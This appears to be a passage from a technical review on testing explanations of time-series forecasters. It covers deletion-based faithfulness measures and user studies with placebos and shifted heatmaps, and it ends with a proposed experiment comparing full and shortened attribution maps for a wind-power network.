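A short explanation can be wrong about the forecasting model, and a correct one can still confuse its reader, so the two problems need separate tests. Researchers can automatically check faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model uses, by altering inputs and running the model again. Testing whether people can use an explanation requires experiments with people, which are much rarer.

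### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes inputs in the order an explanation ranks them and records how the output changes. If the ranking is right, the output should change quickly. In the electricity example, the forecast for the first hour is 109 megawatts, and the scores from highest to lowest are +6, +3, +2, +1, 0 and −3. The table shows how the forecast changes as the readings are replaced with their baseline values in this order. The last column shows the average forecast over random orders, which falls by 9/6 = 1.5 megawatts with each removal.

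| Readings removed | Forecast | Drop | Average drop, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 98 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Average | | 8.7 | 3 |

Ozyegen and colleagues built two measures for forecasters on this idea. The first, AOPCR (area over the perturbation curve for regression), is the average drop after removing the top 1, 2, and so on up to K inputs:

AOPCR(h) = (1/K) × Σ from k = 1 to K of [ ŷ(h) − ŷ(h) without the top k inputs ]

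They then average it over the H forecast steps. With K = 3, the correct ranking scores 8.7 for the first hour and a random ranking scores 3.

The second measure, the ablation percentage threshold (APT), is the share of inputs that must be removed before the forecast changes by a set percentage, so lower is better. With a threshold of 10%, the forecast has to fall below 98.1, which requires removing three of the six readings, or 50%. Removing readings in order of absolute size would take out the −3 reading early, and the forecast would never fall below 100. The APT would then be 100%, the worst value, even though this ranking correctly lists the most influential readings first.

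Ozyegen and colleagues applied both measures to Rossmann drugstore sales and to household electricity use (6 variables over 168 hours), with 12 forecast steps. The forecasting models were a plain feed-forward network, an LSTM and boosted trees. The researchers compared SHAP with omission, a form of feature ablation that replaces inputs with averages. When computing the measures, they replaced deleted inputs with random values from the same variable. The table covers inputs that raised the forecast. The two methods ranked in the same order for inputs that lowered it.

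| Data | Forecaster | Drop, SHAP (% of target's range) | Drop, omission | Inputs removed, SHAP | Inputs removed, omission | Inputs removed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Feed-forward | 0.06 | 0.26 | 64% | 88% | 99% |
| Electricity | LSTM | 11.4 | 8.6 | 14.1% | 13.0% | 52% |
| Electricity | Boosted trees | 7.1 | 6.3 | 35% | 48% | 73% |
| Sales | Feed-forward | 3.7 | 0.3 | 63% | 81% | 84% |
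| Sales | LSTM | 9.5 | 8.5 | 11.7% | 9.3% | 36% |
| Sales | Boosted trees | 7.9 | 6.6 | 15% | 23% | 61% |

(The caption in the paper says that lower drops are better, but the formula implies the opposite.)

SHAP was better on both measures for the boosted trees. For the LSTM, SHAP produced larger drops but needed more deletions to reach the threshold. Ozyegen and colleagues recommend omission for the LSTM because omission is simpler and takes less computation.

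### Why the ranking of methods changes

The LSTM results differ partly because the two measures delete different numbers of inputs. AOPCR used K = 10, about 1% of the 1,008 electricity inputs, while reaching the other measure's threshold required deleting more than 130. SHAP was better at choosing the first ten inputs, and omission was slightly better over the first hundred or so. The first ten matter more for a shortened explanation because the reader never sees the rest. Ozyegen and colleagues call their choices of K and the threshold arbitrary, so a fair comparison should show the whole perturbation curve.

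Test results also depend on the replacement value. Suppose a test replaces readings with the average of the current window instead of the baseline. As with Dynamask's local averages, replacing the temperatures then changes nothing, and replacing the latest demand reading lowers the forecast by 2 megawatts instead of 6. A method that ranks the latest temperature second would do well in the baseline test and badly in this one. In the tests on sales and electricity data, omission with the long-run average always beat omission with the window's average. However, those tests drew their random replacement values from the variable's whole distribution, which favours the long-run average. Menadjiev and colleagues evaluated GRAIL under both on-manifold and off-manifold removal, which makes this kind of advantage easier to spot.

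Another choice is how to combine the forecast steps. The latest temperature's opposite effects on the two hours cancel if the test averages signed changes rather than absolute ones. Ozyegen and colleagues average signed changes, which does no harm if each forecast step has its own ranking but can hide large effects if all the steps share one. They also suggest multiplying the change at each later step by another factor of γ, so that near forecasts count more.

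### Training a network to expect deletions

Deleting readings can also produce series unlike those the network was trained on. Retraining the network on the altered series avoids this problem. But in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2023), Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues object that the retrained network may rely on different inputs, so the test no longer shows which inputs the original network used. They instead trained their classifiers from the start on series in which random blocks of noise covered up to 80% of the length. Their test then replaces readings with the same kind of noise the classifiers saw in training.

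The study compared six attribution methods on three networks and three datasets: artificial series, engine-sensor readings (FordA) and heartbeats. Its main measure is the area under a curve that shows the relative drop in class probability as more of the top-ranked readings are deleted. A larger area is better. The table shows four of the nine combinations of network and dataset.

| Network | Data | Shapley sampling | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP | Random |
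|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Artificial | 0.554 | 0.480 | 0.291 | 0.302 |
| Convolutional | Heartbeats | 0.341 | 0.313 | 0.025 | 0.047 |
| Transformer | Artificial | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.362 | 0.407 |
| Transformer | FordA | 0.650 | 0.438 | 0.272 | 0.248 |

Shapley sampling, which averages an input's contribution over random orderings of the inputs, was best or tied for best in eight of the nine combinations. KernelSHAP scored below random in four, although it also estimates Shapley values. It probably had too few samples, because the artificial series have 3,000 inputs and KernelSHAP estimates all their scores in a single regression. A poor result for "SHAP" can therefore come from a bad estimate rather than from the Shapley value itself.

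A second measure also deletes readings from the bottom of the ranking, which should hardly affect the output. If T is the area for top-ranked readings and B the area for bottom-ranked ones, it is

T × (1 − B) / (T + 1 − B)

The measure's maximum is 0.5, because the formula lacks the factor of 2 in the usual harmonic mean, so the best value in the study, 0.303, is better than it looks. Shapley sampling generally scored best on this measure too, but for the convolutional network, DeepLiftShap, a faster approximation, scored best on all three datasets.

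Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the size of a score is meaningful. If a group of readings holds 10% of the positive scores, deleting it should cause about 10% of the drop. None of the methods met this standard, and they conclude that the scores rank the readings but don't measure their shares of the prediction. Part of the mismatch is unavoidable, because even exact scores can fail this check. In the earlier model that outputs 1 only if a, b and c are all present, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3, yet deleting any one of them removes the entire output. Still, a bar twice as long may not mean an effect twice as large.

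This is the most careful of these deletion tests, but it covers only classifiers. It also requires networks trained with noise, so a company can't use it to check explanations of a forecaster already in use.

### Tidy maps can be wrong

Smoothness measures how little the scores change between neighbouring cells, and sparsity measures how few cells have large scores. Both are calculated without running the model. In the electricity example, giving all six readings a score of 1.5 makes a perfectly smooth map that adds up to the correct 9 megawatts. Giving all 9 to demand at lag 3 makes the sparsest map possible, even though that reading has no effect on the forecast. A low roughness figure, such as the one for NVExplain's weather map, therefore describes only how the map looks.

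People can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it either. In *A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Techniques for Short-Term Energy Forecasting*, Omura (2025) had three specialists rate the fidelity of two kinds of SHAP plot, but their ratings only show how convincing the plots seemed. All three found the plots mentally demanding.

### Longer explanations take longer to check

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested whether shortening an explanation saves time. They recruited 600 people online and kept 452 who had passed the practice questions. Participants read an invented alien's preferences or symptoms, a list of rules, and a recommended meal or medicine, and had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

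The lists had 2, 6 or 10 lines. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds for meals and 3.3 for medicines, so ten lines took about half a minute longer than two. People were also less satisfied with longer lists. Accuracy changed little, though the researchers had told people to put accuracy first and had excluded those who did badly during practice.

Explanations built from concepts can take longer to read when they introduce new terms. People took 12 to 15 seconds longer when a list of rules defined a term, such as "windy" for "coughing or checking the news", and used it in later rules than when the list repeated the full description each time. They also preferred the lists without the new term. The definitions added lines, which may account for part of the difference. But a name shortens an explanation only if the reader already knows what it means. A grid operator would probably find "morning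 peak" helpful, but may not be helped by a concept invented for one forecasting model.

The researchers wrote the rules themselves, so the experiment measures how much effort it takes to follow an explanation, not whether it helps people understand a real model.

### Explanations against a placebo

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave 796 people a more practical task. Participants saw explanations of two models that predict Airbnb prices and chose the model they expected to be more accurate. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test used New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer. Each person made ten choices.

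Some people saw SHAP scores, some saw the weights of a ridge or lasso linear model, and some saw a placebo of random numbers drawn as the same kind of bar chart. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The sparse dataset had eight more features than the dense one, most of them yes-or-no categories.

| Data | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random (placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 69.5 | 54.3 | 46.7 | 60.2 |
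| Dense | 52.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 49.5 |
| Overall | 61.6 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 54.8 |

SHAP beat the placebo by 7 percentage points overall, mostly because of the sparse data. On those data, people who saw ridge weights made worse choices than people who saw random numbers.

The placebo result was 60.2%, even though random bars contain no information about the models. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller displayed error, despite instructions not to rely on it. That rule gives the right answer in six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones, which almost exactly matches the placebo groups' results. Without a placebo, the researchers might have credited SHAP with the whole difference between 69.5% and 50%.

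The charts showed between 1 and 19 features, and Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number mattered. But their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect. Its interval runs from −0.03 to 0.06 in log-odds. If that is the effect of each additional feature, adding 18 features could change a 50% success rate to anywhere from 37% to 75%.

### A sales forecast explained to lay readers

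*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (Saluja, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) studied a real forecasting problem, predicting how many deals a consultancy in Helsinki would close each month. The model was a support vector regression, not a deep network, and its inputs were five kinds of sales activity, such as client meetings, in that month and the three before. Sixty people, most with university degrees, each looked at ten forecasts. Twenty saw the top five inputs according to LIME, twenty saw the top five according to SHAP, and twenty saw no explanation.

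Saluja and colleagues asked people whether an explanation had helped them understand a forecast. The answer was yes in 86 of 200 cases with LIME and 82 of 200 with SHAP. They asked people who saw no explanation whether they understood the forecast, and the answer was yes in 7 of 200 cases. They conclude that the explanations greatly helped, but the groups answered different questions. Even with an explanation, most answers were "no", and nobody had to demonstrate their understanding.

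The two methods also explained the same forecast differently. For December 2018, LIME ranked the time spent in meetings first and gave it a strong negative effect. SHAP ranked the previous month's meetings about top clients first, and all five of its inputs had positive effects. Participants found the two methods about equally helpful, so their answers don't show which explanation was closer to the model.

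### How accurate does a heatmap have to be?

In a time-series experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled how accurate a heatmap was and measured whether people could predict the model's output from it.

Each series had 200 time steps and a single variable. The researchers generated a random, wandering line and added either a peak or a valley lasting 30 steps at a random position. A simulated classifier labelled the series A for a peak and B for a valley. The random line had peaks and valleys of its own, so people needed the heatmap to find the one that determined the label. The heatmap showed its position but not which class to choose.

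Two hundred people with at least a bachelor's degree took part, about 50 in each of four groups. They predicted the label for 20 series and saw the correct answer after each one, then predicted another 20 without feedback. The groups differed only in how far the highlighted region was from the true one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the true region | Shift, in time steps | Correct predictions | People who named the rule |
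|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | about 5 | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 9 | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | about 14 | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Shifting the heatmap by nine steps in a series of 200 removed most of the benefit, even though it would still look nearly right on a screen. A likely reason is that a shifted region shows the side of a peak, which looks like a trend, and some participants named trends as the rule. Methods that spread credit beyond the edges of a pattern, as sliding windows can, may therefore mislead people more than one would expect from their faithfulness scores.

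Baer and colleagues interpret the results as showing a threshold between 70% and 100%, because accuracy hardly fell between the last two groups. But accuracy in the 70% group was already close to chance, so it could not fall much further, and a steady decline to chance would look the same. The comparison between the 100% and 85% groups was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Differences of this size between real methods are plausible, so it remains unclear whether they matter to users.

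Even a perfect heatmap helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, while many of the others did little better than chance. Of the high scorers, 12 named the correct rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of the 11 who didn't name the correct rule may have learned to use the pattern without being able to describe it. Across all the groups, 23 people described the highlighting but not the shape of the line beneath it.

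People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the system worked. In the 70% group 40% still agreed, and in the 55% group 37% did, although their predictions were close to chance. Ratings correlated modestly with accuracy when the heatmap was fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), and mostly did not otherwise.

The study had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether an inaccurate heatmap is worse than none. It also used a simple rule, one variable and two classes. A heatmap for a forecasting model would be much harder to read, with several variables and a separate set of scores for each forecast step.

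### Examples instead of scores

Another way to shorten an explanation is to show a few well-chosen forecasts. *INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) selects short windows that contain steep trends, values outside the normal range or sudden changes of direction. From the highest-scoring candidates, it picks the window least similar to those already chosen, so the reader doesn't see the same event repeatedly.

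Three intensive-care doctors reviewed such examples for a model that predicts heart rate and preferred them to the alternatives. In a separate study on stock prices, participants understood the model's overall behaviour better with these examples than with examples chosen another way. That study doesn't show that examples work better than attribution maps.

The selection rules use only the data, so two forecasters would get the same examples, which makes their forecasts easy to compare side by side. But the examples show when a forecaster does well or badly, not which inputs it uses, so the grid operator would still need attributions to find out whether it used the warm weather.

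### Liking, predicting and deciding

The large benefit that Saluja and colleagues found and the small one that Dinu and colleagues found are compatible, because the first study compared explanations with no explanation and recorded opinions, while the second compared them with a convincing placebo and counted correct choices. People in the sales study gave a favourable answer in 41% to 43% of cases, close to the share who claimed to understand the system in Baer and colleagues' two least accurate groups. The tasks and questions differ, but people can give favourable opinions at that rate without being able to predict the model. The TSXplain survey has the same problem, since people rated texts as relevant and correct without being able to check the classifier.

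Trust is an even worse proxy for understanding. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of displaying the same scores for biased models and found that better comprehension was associated with lower trust, which is a good outcome if the model doesn't deserve trust. None of the models were for time series.

The results on length are compatible too. Extra lines take time to read when someone is checking a recommendation against rules, because every line might apply, whereas someone choosing between two models can look at the longest bars and ignore the rest. None of these experiments tested anything like a full attribution map for a forecaster. The longest rule list had 10 lines, the longest bar chart had 19 features, and the heatmaps covered 200 time steps of one variable, while a full map for the wind-power network has 8,064 scores per forecast. Research on other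 kinds of explanation has a similar gap. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a review of counterfactuals for time-series classifiers, notes that most work has studied algorithms rather than the people who use them.

### Comparing full maps with shortened ones

A direct test could use the wind-power network and one set of attributions for everyone. Four groups would see the same readings and forecasts, with different explanations:

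- **Full map:** all 8,064 scores, in 24 heatmaps.
- **Shortened map:** the same scores added up over twelve-hour blocks of the past and six-hour blocks of the forecast, which leaves 7 × 4 × 4 = 112.
- **Placebo:** a shortened map from a different forecast.
- **No explanation.**

Before recruiting participants, the researchers should run deletion tests on both maps, with at least two kinds of replacement value. Otherwise a poor result could be caused by inaccurate scores rather than the display.

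Participants' main task would be to predict the network's behaviour. For example, they would say whether the forecast for tomorrow morning would be higher, lower or about the same if the wind had been 2 metres per second slower over the last twelve hours. Running the network with the slower wind gives the correct answer. Saluja and colleagues rejected prediction tasks because a forecast can be any number, but offering three options avoids that difficulty. Some questions should concern single hours or opposite effects within a block, because the shortened map loses these details.

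A second task should involve a decision, such as whether to override a forecast when a wind sensor may be faulty. The researchers would record errors and time for both tasks, and ask for ratings only at the end. Both wind-power engineers and lay people should take part, since knowing the subject may help people read a map or lead them to see what they expect.

The study would need more people than the heatmap experiment. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 per group, enough to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points if individual results had a standard deviation of 17.3. The standard deviation in the group with correct heatmaps was 23.7. At that level, detecting the same difference would take about 94 people per group, or roughly 375 in total. That many engineers would be hard to find, so each might have to try several kinds of map, in random order and with different forecasts.
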